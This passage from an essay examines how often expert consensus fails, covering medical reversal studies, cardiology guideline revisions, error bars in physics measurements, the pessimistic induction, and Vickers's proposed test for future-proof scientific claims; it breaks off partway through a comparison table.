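The second argument is about probability. There are many ways to go badly wrong, including over prisons, abortion, animals, global poverty and future generations. Suppose that someone is 95% sure that each of 15 practices is not catastrophic. If the 15 judgements are independent, the chance that all of them are right is:

0.95¹⁵ ≈ 46%

But moral judgements are rarely independent. Someone whose basic outlook is sound will tend to be right about many of them. If the judgements were either all right or all wrong, the chance that all 15 are right would be 95%. If no two could be wrong at once, it would be only 25%. Williams notes that some of the possible mistakes exclude each other, since a society can't punish the same criminals both too harshly and too leniently. The 95% confidence in each practice is also only an illustration. At 99.5%, the chance that all 15 are acceptable rises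 to about 93%, though Williams thinks a full list would be much longer than 15.

His argument doesn't help identify which practice is the catastrophe. He concludes that societies should treat moral inquiry as urgent and keep enough money and flexibility in reserve to change course quickly.

The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah tried to narrow the search in a 2010 essay in *The Washington Post*. He suggested three signs that later generations will condemn a practice:

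- People have already heard the arguments against it.
- Its defenders mostly appeal to tradition, human nature or necessity instead of offering a moral case.
- Its supporters avoid learning things that would make them uncomfortable.

Appiah thought that American prisons, industrial meat production, the isolation of the elderly in institutions and damage to the environment fitted the description.

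The first sign applies to too many practices, because somebody has argued against almost everything. Drinking alcohol probably showed all three signs in 1900. Temperance campaigners had made their case for decades, drinkers appealed to custom, and few of them wanted to hear about ruined families. The United States banned alcohol in 1920 and lifted the ban in 1933, and most people today do not condemn their great-grandparents for drinking. The second sign can also miss real wrongs, because people sometimes defend them on moral grounds. In 1837 Senator John C. Calhoun defended American slavery as "a positive good", and eugenicists thought they had a moral duty to future generations.

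The third sign looks the most useful, because people who avoid the facts about a practice often suspect what they would find. It fits meat production well, since many people who eat meat would rather not see inside a slaughterhouse. But squeamishness can produce the same reaction, as it does in the many people who would rather not watch surgery.

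## How often does expert consensus fail?

Researchers have counted failures of expert consensus for several kinds of claim and found no single rate. Depending on the count, between 13% and 40% of tests of medical practices already in use went against the practice. Committees of American heart specialists downgraded or reversed about 9% of their firmest recommendations between one edition of a guideline and the next. Nearly all the counts concern medicine or physics, and none covers moral views like those on slavery or marriage.

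### Why famous cases cannot give a rate

Continental drift and the cause of ulcers are famous because experts changed their minds about them. Few people write about claims that experts have accepted for a century, such as that the heart pumps blood. Suppose two fields have each had ten famous reversals. If one had settled 50 questions and the other 10,000, their failure rates would be 20% and 0.1%, but counting the reversals would not show the difference.

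The *base rate of failure* is the share of a defined set of consensus claims that experts later reject within a stated period. Calculating it requires choosing the claims without regard to how they turned out, and deciding what counts as failure. The 1977 dietary goals show how these choices can change the result. The advice on fat partly survived if it is treated as one claim, so a strict rule might count it as a failure and a lenient one as a success. If it is treated as four claims, two have lost their official limits, so the failure rate is 50%.

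Lists of ridiculed scientists who turned out to be right have the same problem and can also be inaccurate. In *Learning To Love Scientific Consensus* (Slate Star Codex, 2017), the blogger Scott Alexander checked the first ten entries on a popular list. He thought two, Hannes Alfvén and J Harlen Bretz, fully deserved their place. Astronomers had ignored Alfvén's ideas about plasma in space for about thirty years, and geologists had scorned Bretz for arguing that a gigantic flood carved the landscape of eastern Washington State.

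Alexander gave two more entries half credit. One was Subrahmanyan Chandrasekhar. The astronomer Arthur Eddington attacked his work on black holes, but Niels Bohr and Wolfgang Pauli quietly supported him. The other six didn't fit. For example, Svante Arrhenius's examiners were unimpressed by his thesis on charged atoms, but leading chemists competed to work with him. By the list's own account, nobody had ridiculed Watson and Crick.

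That makes three out of ten. Alexander relied partly on short online biographies, so another checker might score some entries differently. But even an accurate list could not show how often mavericks are right, because it leaves out all the mavericks who were wrong.

### Testing medical practices already in use

A *medical reversal* is a finding from a better study that a practice already in use does not work or does harm. For *A decade of reversal* (2013), Vinay Prasad and colleagues classified every original article that one leading medical journal published from 2001 to 2010. Of the 363 articles that tested an established practice, 146 found it no better than a lesser treatment, 138 supported it and 79 were inconclusive. Those 146 reversals can yield very different percentages:

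| Reversals as a share of | Number of articles | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusive tests of an established practice | 284 | 51% |
| All tests of an established practice | 363 | 40% |
| All articles about a medical practice | 1,344 | 11% |
| All original articles | 2,044 | 7% |

The 11% is low mainly because 981 of the 1,344 articles tested new practices, which no trial could reverse because doctors had not yet adopted them. If the journal had published more trials of new drugs, the figure would have been lower, even if established practices were no more reliable.

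The 40% has a better denominator, but it covers only the practices that researchers chose to test. Suppose that doctors use 1,000 practices, researchers test 100 of them, and 40 fail. If all the untested practices work, the failure rate for medicine as a whole is 4%. If the untested practices fail half as often as the tested ones, it is:

(40 + 0.20 × 900) ÷ 1,000 = 22%

Researchers have little reason to run trials of practices that obviously work, such as setting a broken leg, so the rate for all practices is probably below 40%. But many untested practices have never had good evidence, so the rate could still be high.

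Two later reviews found lower shares. *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) examined 3,017 randomised trials, 1,644 of which tested established practices, and identified 396 reversals. That is 24% of the trials of established practices, the share comparable to Prasad's 40%. *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis of high-impact oncology journals* (Haslam, Gill and colleagues, 2021) found 64 reversals among 495 trials of established cancer practices, or 13%. Doctors had typically used the practice for at least nine years before the trial that reversed it.

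Haslam and colleagues also report that reversals made up only 4% of all 1,542 cancer trials. Two-thirds of those trials tested new practices, so the 4% figure doesn't support their suggestion that most cancer practices have evidence behind them.

The 40%, 24% and 13% figures come from different journals and overlapping years, and the last covers only cancer, so the fall doesn't show that medicine is improving.

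### What counts as a reversal?

In all three counts, a practice can qualify as reversed merely because a study failed to show a benefit. Herrera-Perez and colleagues include mammograms for women in their forties because of a 2006 trial of 160,921 women. The death rate from breast cancer was 17% lower among women assigned to yearly screening, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 34% lower to 4% higher. This result is compatible with a useful benefit, and official American advice again favours screening women in their forties.

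Thigh-length compression stockings for stroke patients are a much clearer case. Blood clots were about as common with the stockings (10.0%) as without them (10.5%), and adverse events were more common (5% versus 1%).

Herrera-Perez and colleagues checked their reversals against systematic reviews, which combine the evidence from many studies. Reviews confirmed 209 of the 396, while the others had an inconclusive review or none. If only confirmed reversals counted, the share of tested practices that failed would drop from 24% to 13%. In the cancer count it would drop from 13% to 4%, though mostly because nobody had reviewed the unconfirmed practices.

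Many of the practices were never a consensus either. Haslam and colleagues counted any practice with documented use outside trials, even if few doctors had adopted it. The 2019 list includes wearable fitness trackers for weight loss and vitamin A supplements for newborns in Africa, although the World Health Organization had said there was too little evidence to make a recommendation about the supplements.

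Broader searches have the same difficulty with definitions. *Towards understanding the de-adoption of low-value clinical practices* (Niven, Mrklas and colleagues, 2015) reviewed 109 publications about abandoning such practices and found estimates of their prevalence from 16% to 46%. One Australian team had identified 156 potentially unsafe or ineffective practices, partly through "opportunistic sampling" of people involved in health care. The list is useful to a health ministry, but it can't give a rate without a total number of practices to divide by.

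### How long do official recommendations last?

Official recommendations are closer to consensus than practices that doctors simply use, because a committee of specialists has agreed on them. *Recommendation Reversals in Gastroenterology Clinical Practice Guidelines* (Gholami, Khan and colleagues, 2021) compared successive editions of guidelines from 1990 to 2019 and found only 11 reversals across 129 topics. For example, an American society recommended antibiotics before some endoscopies in 2003 to prevent heart infections, then advised against them in 2008.

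The reversals came from 10 guidelines, or about 8% of the topics. Each guideline contains many recommendations, so the rate per recommendation must be much lower. But the definition was strict, counting a reversal only if a society advised against something it had once recommended and did not replace it with a new recommendation. The switch to antibiotics for ulcers might not count, because doctors replaced the old treatment with a better one.

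Gholami and colleagues suggest two reasons why guideline reversals are much rarer than one would expect from the 40% figure. Most recommendations in gastroenterology rest on weak evidence, and researchers may rarely test them. Specialist societies may also keep recommending a practice after good evidence contradicts it. If so, the low count partly reflects a lack of testing and the societies' reluctance to change their recommendations.

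Testing can change a recommendation. American and European guidelines once recommended the drug pentoxifylline for some patients with severe alcoholic hepatitis, after a trial in which it reduced deaths. Nine later trials found that it did not improve short-term survival, and both guidelines dropped the recommendation in 2018.

Cardiology provides the most useful count. Neuman, Goldstein and colleagues (2014) took 619 recommendations from 11 American guidelines published between 1998 and 2007 and looked for each one in the next edition. All 619 were in the strongest class, meaning that doctors should use the treatment or procedure. This method avoids the problem with famous cases because recommendations were included whether or not they later failed.

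The committees kept 80.0% of the recommendations, downgraded or reversed 9.2%, and left out 10.8%. The 9.2% therefore includes some erosion as well as reversal. Omissions are harder to interpret, because a committee may drop advice that has become too obvious to need stating. The type of evidence made a large difference:

| Evidence behind the recommendation | Kept in the next edition |
|---|---|
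| Several randomised trials | 90.5% |
| One randomised trial, or observational studies | 81.0% |
| Expert opinion | 73.7% |

According to NEJM Journal Watch, committees downgraded or reversed only 3.8% of the recommendations that several trials supported. The committees had worded all 619 recommendations with the same confidence, so someone deciding how far to trust a firm recommendation should ask what evidence supports it.

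Many cardiology recommendations still rest on little evidence. *Rigour of development of European Society of Cardiology, American College of Cardiology and American Heart Association guidelines* covers 76 guidelines from 2013 to 2024. Only 14.1% of their recommendations had the highest grade of evidence, while 46.0% had the lowest, expert opinion. The share with the highest grade hardly changed over those 12 years.

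In Neuman's count, the organisations that wrote the advice also decided whether to withdraw it. A committee that was slow to admit a mistake would have made its recommendations look durable, and better evidence can't fix this weakness.

### Why single findings fail more often

One study's conclusion is not a consensus, though critics of experts often cite studies that later turned out to be wrong. In 2002 Thierry Poynard and colleagues published a study of how long conclusions about liver disease stay true. Clough's *Keeping up with medical ‘truth’* reports that the conclusions had a half-life of 45 years and that only 26% survived for 50 years.

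These figures sound worse than they are because the half-life counts obsolete conclusions as failures. *Hirsch Index and Truth Survival in Clinical Research* (Poynard, Thabut and colleagues, 2010) updated the study of 474 articles published from 1945 to 1999. A panel of liver specialists considered 60% of the conclusions still true in 2009, 19% obsolete and 21% false. An accurate finding about a treatment no longer in use could count as obsolete, and calling it an error would be misleading.

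The 2002 analysis also assumed that failed conclusions lasted until the panel judged them in 2000. A conclusion from 1945 that experts had rejected by 1950 would have counted as surviving for 55 years. The update estimated when each conclusion had failed, and still found a half-life of 45 years. The specialists changed only five of their 474 verdicts between the two studies, and two of those changes favoured the original article.

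Highly cited studies are a little closer to consensus because other researchers have at least noticed them, though researchers can cite a study heavily without agreeing that it has settled the question. *Contradicted and Initially Stronger Effects in Highly Cited Clinical Research* (Ioannidis, 2005) documents cases in which later studies contradicted a prominent result or found a weaker effect.

In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration reported the results of testing single findings in psychology by repeating 100 studies. Bailey (2016), in *Not Normal*, could compare 87 of the original results with their repeats. In 27 cases (31%), the two differed by more than twice their combined uncertainty, which should happen only about 5% of the time if the stated uncertainties are accurate.

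Replication projects show how far to trust a published result, but they don't measure how often consensus fails, because many of the results they test were never widely accepted in the field. When a surprising new finding fails to replicate, the failure may even support what experts believed before.

A consensus usually rests on several studies, which should make it more reliable. Suppose that 30% of single findings are misleading, and that three teams reach the same conclusion. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three findings are misleading is:

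0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7%

But the errors may not be independent, because scientists often share methods and assumptions. If all three teams relied on the same faulty instrument, the chance could be as high as 30%.

### Error bars in physics

Physicists publish a margin of error with each measurement, so later researchers can check how often the margin was too small. *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (Henrion and Fischhoff, 1986, reprinted 2002) describes Robert Millikan's 1912 measurement of the electron's charge. Fifteen years later it turned out to be off by 0.6%, or three standard deviations, because Millikan had used a faulty value for the viscosity of air.

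Measurements that agree with each other can also be wrong. Before 1973, six measurements of a quantity in particle physics agreed reasonably well. More accurate measurements since then have differed from the old average by about seven standard deviations, and nobody had found anything in how the experiments were done that explained the difference.

According to the blog Overcoming Bias, Henrion and Fischhoff found that 7% of 306 estimates of particle properties fell outside a range when only 2% should have. In seven smaller sets of estimates, between 7% and 57% fell outside the range, with a median of 14%.

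Bailey made a much larger comparison, using 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities. He compared every pair of measurements of the same quantity by dividing the difference between them by their combined uncertainty. For example, if one team reports 80 ± 3 and another reports 100 ± 4:

(100 − 80) ÷ √(3² + 4²) = 20 ÷ 5 = 4

If the error bars are accurate and errors follow the usual bell curve, a gap this large should occur only about 6 times in 100,000. Large gaps were far more common than that:

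| Measurements compared | More than 2 uncertainties apart | More than 5 apart |
|---|---|---|
| Expected from the bell curve | 4.6% | 0.00006% |
| Medical research | 18% | 2.0% |
| Particle physics | 16% | 2.4% |
| Nuclear physics | 16% | 3.3% |
| Seven physical constants | 22% | 7.8% |
| Laboratories measuring the same thing without knowing the expected answer | 35% | 12% |

The physical constants did worse than particle physics in general, which is surprising because physicists take particular care over the constants. Bailey found that Newton's gravitational constant, which is notoriously hard to measure, accounted for some of the largest gaps.

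The last row may also show what happens when scientists don't know what answer to expect. Physicists may look harder for mistakes after an unexpected result than after an expected one. The comparison isn't clean, because these laboratories included commercial ones and worked on different problems. But Bailey also found that physics measurements published within a few years of each other agree more closely, which suggests that shared expectations or methods influence the results.

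The speed of light is a well-known example of this effect. Measurements between 1935 and 1941 converged on a value about 17 km per second below the modern one. The physicists of 1941 were too confident in their figure, but it was wrong by only about 0.006%, so the later correction refined it rather than overturned it.

Other errors come from causes that nobody has thought of. For the first five years of experiments at LEP, a large particle collider, nobody considered that local trains might affect a measurement of a particle's mass. Better monitoring then showed that electric current leaking from the railway was disturbing the collider's magnetic field.

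Physicists have an advantage in finding such mistakes because their measurements keep getting more precise. In nuclear and particle physics, the uncertainty typically halves about every 15 years. A new medical study is usually less precise than the best earlier one, since halving the uncertainty can cost nearly four times as much. Mistaken medical results may therefore take longer to refute.

### Rates by type of claim

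The counts differ too much in what they call a failure for an average to mean anything:

| Claims examined | What counted as failure | Share that failed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established medical practices, 363 tests, 2001–2010 | No better than a lesser treatment | 40% | *A decade of reversal* |
| Established medical practices, 1,644 trials, 2003–2017 | No better than a prior or lesser treatment | 24% | Herrera-Perez and colleagues |
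| Established cancer practices, 495 trials, 2009–2018 | No better than a prior or lesser treatment | 13% | Haslam and colleagues |
| Gastroenterology guidelines, 129 topics, 1990–2019 | At least one recommendation reversed and not replaced | 8% | Gholami and colleagues |
| Strongest cardiology recommendations, 619 | Downgraded or reversed in the next edition | 9% | Neuman and colleagues |
| Conclusions of single liver studies, 474, 1945–1999 | Judged false in 2009 | 21% | Poynard and colleagues |
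| Results of single psychology studies, 87 | Repeat differed by more than twice the combined uncertainty | 31% | Bailey |
| Estimates of particle properties, 306 | Outside a range that should miss 2% | 7% | Overcoming Bias |

None of these researchers took a list of factual claims that nearly all the relevant experts accepted and followed each one for decades. The cardiology count comes closest, but it covers recommendations rather than factual claims, and only over a single revision. The table is therefore not a test of the philosopher Peter Vickers's claim that a strict enough consensus has never failed.

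The table also has no rate for consensus in the social sciences. The psychology figure covers individual results, and the claims that economists or sociologists treat as settled may be more or less reliable than those. A researcher could estimate the rate by listing claims that textbooks from, say, 1970 stated without argument, and asking specialists today which they still accept.

The largest gap in the evidence is on moral consensus. Old poll questions could provide a starting list, which would include Americans' disapproval of interracial marriage in 1958, a consensus that later reversed. The list would also need the moral views that nearly everyone held in 1958 and still holds, but pollsters had less reason to ask about those. Even a complete list would show only how often moral consensus changes, not how often it was mistaken.

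## Which agreements can be expected to last?

Measured failure rates don't show whether a particular agreement will last, so predicting whether biologists will still accept evolution in a hundred years requires a way to tell secure claims from shaky ones. Some philosophers think the history of science gives us reason to doubt every current theory, however successful. Others, including Peter Vickers of Durham University, think outsiders can already identify many claims that scientists will never abandon.

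### The pessimistic induction

In 1893 the novelist Leo Tolstoy predicted that later generations would regard some of the science of his day much as his own generation regarded medieval scholasticism. Two years later the physiologist Charles Richet replied that history also gives grounds for optimism. In 1823 two scientists had been almost sure that nobody would ever isolate the substance that colours blood, but chemists isolated haemoglobin within about forty years. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* places this exchange in a public quarrel in France over whether science was "bankrupt".

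The best-known modern version of Tolstoy's argument comes from Laudan (1981), in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*. Philosophers call it the *pessimistic induction* and usually state it roughly like this:

1. Many past theories were successful. They explained a wide range of facts and made predictions that came true.
2. Most of those theories were about things that scientists now think do not exist.
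3. A theory about things that do not exist cannot be even approximately true.
4. So success is a poor sign of truth.
5. Success is the main reason for believing today's theories, so they are probably false too.

Laudan listed twelve such theories, including phlogiston, the crystalline spheres of ancient astronomy, and caloric, a fluid once thought to be heat. The best example is the aether. In the early nineteenth century Augustin Fresnel's theory of light, which relied on an aether, led to the strange prediction that the shadow of a round disc should have a bright spot at its centre. Experimenters found the spot. Laudan guessed that for every successful theory whose subject turned out to be real, half a dozen other successful theories were about things that did not exist.

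Laudan also used mid-twentieth-century geology as an example. Between 1920 and 1960, geologists explained a great deal while wrongly believing that continents don't move. Wegener's theory that they do move was closer to the truth but had little success for about thirty years. So we can't tell whether a theory is true just from whether it succeeds.

Laudan himself wanted to establish step 4, because other philosophers had argued that only truth could explain success. Many readers went on to step 5, a much bolder claim.

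In 2006 the philosopher Kyle Stanford proposed a different induction, about the theories scientists fail to think of. Scientists often accept a theory because they have ruled out its rivals, but they can only rule out rivals that someone has thought of. Repeatedly, nobody had conceived of the theory that eventually won when its predecessor was accepted, although the evidence at the time supported both about equally well. Physicists in 1850 could not have compared Newton's theory of gravity with Einstein's, and today's scientists are probably missing some alternatives too.

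This is a serious worry about fundamental physics, but it fits the history of medicine and geology less well. Continental drift had been proposed decades before most geologists accepted it, and two early researchers had blamed bacteria for ulcers. In both cases, the experts neglected an alternative they could have looked up. It is also hard to imagine a new theory that would show dinosaurs never existed.

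### How far the replies succeed

The philosopher Stathis Psillos answers Laudan by arguing that a successful prediction supports only the parts of a theory that produced it. Alai, in *Second-Level Evidence for Future-Proof Science*, illustrates the point with swans. Someone who believes all swans are white will correctly predict the colour of the next swan in Urbino, Italy. The belief is false, because some Australian swans are black, but the prediction depended only on the part about Urbino. Similarly, Pierre-Simon Laplace used the caloric theory to predict the speed of sound in air, but Psillos argues the prediction did not depend on heat being a fluid. If the parts that produce successful predictions usually survive, the history of science contains much more continuity than Laudan's list suggests.

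Kyle Stanford objects that a philosopher who already knows which parts of an old theory survived will tend to decide that those parts produced its successes. Psillos replies that we can judge which parts produced the successes separately from which parts survived, and uses Einstein as an example. Newton's theory explained 531 arcseconds per century of the slow rotation of Mercury's orbit, which was most of it, and Einstein could credit that success to Newton's law of attraction without relying on his own theory.

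Psillos is right about that case. But Alai, who broadly agrees with him, concedes that scientists can rarely tell in advance which parts of a theory are essential. The reply therefore explains well why false theories sometimes worked, but it does little to help someone decide which parts of a current theory to trust.

Ludwig Fahrbach's reply is that most science is recent. The number of scientific papers has doubled about every 15 to 20 years for three centuries. With a doubling time of 20 years, the share of all scientific work that was done more than 80 years ago is:

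(1/2)⁴ = 1/16 ≈ 6%

Laudan's examples come from that small early share, and Fahrbach argues that the best theories of the last 50 to 80 years have hardly changed.

Brad Wray points out that people could have made the same argument earlier. The calculation gives 6% in any year, as long as growth is steady, so a physicist in 1890 could have used it to argue that the aether theory would last. Florian Müller adds that the basic results of a science often take little work, while later ones take much more, so ten times as many papers need not mean ten times as much testing. Scientists have also had less time to find errors in recent theories.

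Wray's objection goes too far if it means that every period is equally likely to be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Einstein's theory of gravity would then be as likely to be overturned as Aristotle's crystalline spheres were, despite the far better evidence for Einstein's theory. Fahrbach has shown that old theories are unrepresentative of current ones, but this doesn't establish that current theories are safe from being overturned, because that depends on how well scientists have tested each one.

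Moti Mizrahi tried to replace Laudan's list with a random sample. He collected 124 examples of things called theories and drew 40 at random. About 72% were still accepted, 15% had been abandoned and 12% were under debate. If Laudan's guess of six failed theories for every one that lasted held in general, about 86% should have failed. The 15% figure is imprecise because it represents only six theories, and its margin of error runs from roughly 7% to 29%. The sample probably also leaves out many abandoned theories, because people write less about theories that nobody uses. It is good evidence that Laudan's list was unrepresentative, but it can't reliably show how often theories fail.

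Peter Lewis found a problem with the logic as well. Suppose that scientists in some early period propose 1,000 theories, of which only 20 are true. All the true ones succeed, and so do 5% of the false ones:

successful and true: 20

successful and false: 0.05 × 980 = 49

share of successful theories that are true: 20 ÷ 69 ≈ 29%

Most successful theories in this period are false, as Laudan says, because true theories are so rare. Success is still a good test, since 95% of false theories fail it. If half of the 1,000 theories were true, about 95% of the successful ones would be true (500 ÷ 525). So even a long list of successful but false theories can't establish step 4 without some idea of what share of all theories, successful or not, were true.

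The replies make step 5 unconvincing as a claim about all of science. The induction still has some force against theories about what the world is ultimately made of, since those have changed most. It has much less force against claims like "smoking causes lung cancer", which don't depend on any such theory.

### Vickers's test

Vickers calls a claim *future-proof* if scientists will never give it up, so long as science continues. Since even most scientists can't master all the evidence, he thinks outsiders should assess the scientific community instead. A claim is future-proof if the relevant community is large, international and diverse, and at least 95% of its members would call the claim a scientific fact. Vickers holds that no claim that met this standard has ever been overturned. A claim that falls short may still be true. For example, he doesn't think the asteroid explanation of the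 dinosaurs' extinction has met the standard yet.

Vickers explained the reasoning to Bacevic in *When is a Fact a Fact?* Scientists differ in their politics, their attitudes to risk, and how readily they accept new ideas, which some resist for years. So it takes a huge amount of evidence to get nearly all of them to agree, and a community that has reached such agreement is much less likely to be wrong than any one member.

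Vickers's best evidence comes from claims that scientists could later check with new instruments. Geologists had already agreed that the continents move when satellites first measured the movement and confirmed it. Checks like this are valuable because a satellite's measurements don't depend on what geologists expect. Vickers says later technology has never overturned a solid international consensus.

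Whether a claim passes the test depends heavily on its exact wording. Vickers considers it an established fact that South America split from Africa about 140 million years ago, but he warns that serious disagreements can begin as soon as anyone explains why it did. He also thinks that few claims in the social sciences qualify, because terms like "disorder" are disputed. Narrow claims are therefore more likely to pass, and testing a whole theory may give a different answer from testing each of its parts.

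### Did past failures really fall short of the test?

Almost nobody surveyed scientists before the late twentieth century, so Vickers has to estimate what past communities believed. This is easy enough for the view that continents are fixed, since geologists outside America were divided over continental drift and there was no international consensus to overturn.

The aether is a harder case for Vickers's criterion. Laudan reports that Maxwell thought it better confirmed than any other theoretical entity in physics. It is a counterexample if 95% of physicists in 1880 would have called it a fact, but no survey exists to show whether they would have. Vickers replies that the nineteenth-century physics community was not diverse enough, since about 99% of physicists were men.

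That answer looks ad hoc. Men can disagree about physics, so Vickers would need to show that including more women would have produced more doubt about the aether. And if agreement in an all-male community doesn't count, then neither do most of the agreements from that period that turned out to be right, such as the agreement that the heart pumps blood. That leaves Vickers with communities that became diverse fairly recently, whose claims have had only a few decades to be overturned.

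The 2023 survey about COVID-19 also casts doubt on the 95% threshold. According to Alai, Vickers holds that at least about 6% of specialists still disputed each widely accepted claim that was later overturned. But nearly 7% of the scientists in Vickers's own survey withheld their agreement. If a claim can be secure despite that much dissent, then the same level of dissent over an overturned claim doesn't show that it never had a real consensus behind it.

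Some of this dissent probably isn't about the evidence. Vickers and colleagues suggest that some scientists think nothing in science should be beyond reasonable doubt. One participant explained that a virus had triggered COVID-19, but that lifestyle and other illnesses were among its causes. Others may enjoy disagreeing. The American geologist Arthur Mirsky later admitted that he had needled supporters of continental drift by sounding more opposed to it than he was.

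Words like "fact" and "cause" also make scientists' answers noisier. Coda Story reports that when Vickers tried out a question about the colour of grass, his colleagues argued over whether objects have colours at all. Vickers and his colleagues now recommend asking scientists to compare a new claim with one that everybody regards as secure, which avoids much of this problem but can't be done with scientists who have died.

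### Asking before the answer is known

Surveying scientists now could eventually provide the record that Vickers lacks. His team has begun with the search for life beyond Earth, where new evidence may well change people's minds.

| Statement | Who answered | Agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Science has put the viral cause of COVID-19 beyond reasonable doubt | 6,807 scientists, June 2023 | 93.2% |
| Extraterrestrial life probably exists | 521 astrobiologists, 2024 | 86.6% |
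| Scientists have probably discovered ancient life in a rock on Mars | 424 astrobiologists, September–October 2025 | 15.1% |
| Scientists have probably found life on the planet K2-18b | 496 astrobiologists, April–May 2025 | 6.6% |

The 2024 figure, from Durham University's *Do aliens exist?*, is surprisingly high for something nobody has observed, and only about seven points below the figure for the cause of COVID-19. The groups and the wording differed, so the gap means little. But the 2024 figure shows how widely scientists can agree based on general reasoning, and why a threshold as low as 85% would be risky.

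Vickers, Cowie and colleagues used the last two surveys in *Surveys of the scientific community on possible detection of extraterrestrial life* to compare expert opinion with excited headlines. Reuters had reported the "strongest evidence yet" of life on K2-18b, a planet outside the solar system, but 65.3% of astrobiologists surveyed disagreed that scientists had probably found life there. On the Martian rock, 44.6% disagreed and 40.3% chose the neutral answer.

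The team also converted the answers into average degrees of belief, which were 28% for K2-18b and 41% for the rock. These averages are less reliable than the response percentages because the conversion treats a neutral answer as a belief of exactly 50%, while some people who choose "neutral" may only be declining to guess.

Vickers and colleagues plan to repeat both surveys in 2028. If opinion moves, there will be a clear record of what astrobiologists believed in 2025. A few dozen surveys like these on many subjects, repeated over several decades, would test the 95% criterion much better than anything historians can reconstruct. The team may not have the funding to get that far. Linköping University (2025) reported that its network had grown from 30 to 80 institutions, with about 50,000 researchers, but that it was still looking for permanent funding.

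### What does a perfect record prove?

Even if Vickers is right that no qualifying claim has ever failed, the strength of that record depends on how many claims qualified. Suppose that each has the same chance *p* of being overturned, and that the claims are independent. The chance that none of *n* claims fails is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record is the one that would produce such a record 5% of the time:

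(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It gives an upper limit, with 95% confidence, on the failure rate.

| Claims with no failures | 3 ÷ *n* | Exact upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 26% |
| 30 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1% | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

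Alai reports that Vickers lists 30 claims or bodies of knowledge that met the criterion long ago. Even if all 30 have held up, the failure rate could still be nearly 10%. That is no better than the rate for American heart specialists, who downgraded or reversed about 9% of their firmest recommendations in the next edition of their guidelines. Showing that the failure rate is below 1% would take about 300 independent claims, all of which had held up.

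It isn't clear that 30 is the right value for *n*. A body of knowledge such as evolutionary biology contains many separate claims, which would increase *n*. But claims that rest on the same evidence tend to survive or be overturned together, which would reduce it. If the 30 amounted to only 10 independent claims, the limit would rise to 26%.

A worse problem arises if Vickers chose his examples partly because they have lasted, since a list of claims that have lasted contains no failures, however unreliable the criterion is. Even a fair list of claims that met the criterion in, say, 1960 would show only the failures that occurred in the about 65 years since.

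The limit is the worst case that the count allows, and the true rate may be far lower. The fossils are much stronger evidence than the count, so nobody should put the chance that dinosaurs never existed at 10%. But Vickers offers his test to people who can't assess the fossils themselves, and for them the count matters a great deal.

### Why did the experts agree?

Alai accepts the criterion but thinks a record of success isn't enough to justify it. If 95% of scientists could come to agree by following each other, the survival of past agreements would be weak evidence that the next one will last. Vickers accepts that this bandwagon effect is a possible threat. He doesn't fully explain why near-unanimity should be reliable, and relies on the historical record instead.

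Alai tries to fill the gap with risky predictions. In 1846 astronomers found Neptune within about one degree of where Newton's theory had led them to look. A random guess would land that close about 2 times in 360, or 1 in 180. Alai concludes that the chance that the astronomers' hypotheses were false was also 1 in 180.

This confuses the chance that a random guess would be right, which is one in 180, with the chance that the theory is false. The second chance also depends on how plausible the theory was beforehand, as in Lewis's example. The same theory later led one of those astronomers, Urbain Le Verrier, to predict a planet inside Mercury's orbit that doesn't exist. Still, Alai is right that a successful risky prediction can persuade 95% of scientists for good reasons.

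The philosopher Boaz Miller approaches the problem from the other direction, by asking what else could explain an agreement. Experts may agree because they know something, but also because they share an interest or a prejudice, or through luck. Miller argues that knowledge is the best explanation when three conditions hold:

- **Shared standards.** The experts mean the same thing by their terms and agree on what counts as evidence. Otherwise they may be agreeing only on a form of words.
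- **Independent lines of evidence.** Different kinds of evidence appear to support the same conclusion, so a single faulty method is unlikely to explain the agreement.
- **Social diversity.** The experts come from different backgrounds, so a common prejudice or interest is an unlikely explanation too.

These conditions are more useful than a percentage because each rules out a specific kind of error. They also make Vickers's diversity requirement less vague, since the experts need to differ in ways that could affect their judgement of the claim in question. For example, an all-male group is more worrying when the claim is about the effects of education on women than when it is about the aether.

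Naomi Oreskes, the historian who explained why American geologists rejected continental drift, considers criticism most important. In *Why Trust Science?* (2019), she argues that claims earn trust when a diverse community has examined them from many sides and its members are free to object. She does not think that a single scientific method or the honesty of individual scientists makes science reliable. Her examples of science going wrong include the rejection of continental drift, eugenics, and an 1870s theory that higher education would damage women's fertility. Mary Putnam Jacobi, one of the few women then practising medicine, was among that theory's critics.

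Vickers builds on this work but told Bacevic that he disagrees with one conclusion. He says Oreskes thinks history shows that nobody can be sure of anything in science, since the next 500 years should bring changes like those of the last 500. Vickers has the stronger case, because the argument he attributes to Oreskes is another version of the pessimistic induction and treats the existence of dinosaurs and the nature of gravity as equally open to revision. But Oreskes's account of why criticism matters doesn't depend on that argument.

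### Six agreements compared

These ideas suggest signs to look for in any agreement. The table applies them to the old view in each of the five historical cases and to the conclusion that smoking causes lung cancer.

| Claim and date | Direct tests | Independent evidence | Diversity of the experts | Treatment of dissent | Values or interests at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continents do not move (American geologists, 1930) | Weak: nobody could measure the real rate of movement | Weak: the theory of a shrinking Earth had failed | Weak: few had worked in the southern hemisphere | Mixed: critics and supporters shared a volume, but drift faced a stricter standard than land bridges | Low: mostly reputations and habits of work |
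| Excess acid causes ulcers (1980) | Mixed: reducing acid healed ulcers, but they came back | Mixed: surgery and drugs both worked by reducing acid | Weak: few microbiologists took part | Mixed: Greek officials refused Lykoudis a trial, but Marshall was soon in print | Moderate: sales of acid-reducing drugs |
| Everyone should eat less fat (1980) | Weak: no trial had shown that a low-fat diet prevents heart disease | Mixed: comparisons of populations and studies of cholesterol | Mixed: official bodies disagreed | Mixed: dissenters published, but critics accused them of conflicts of interest | High: food industries and public health |
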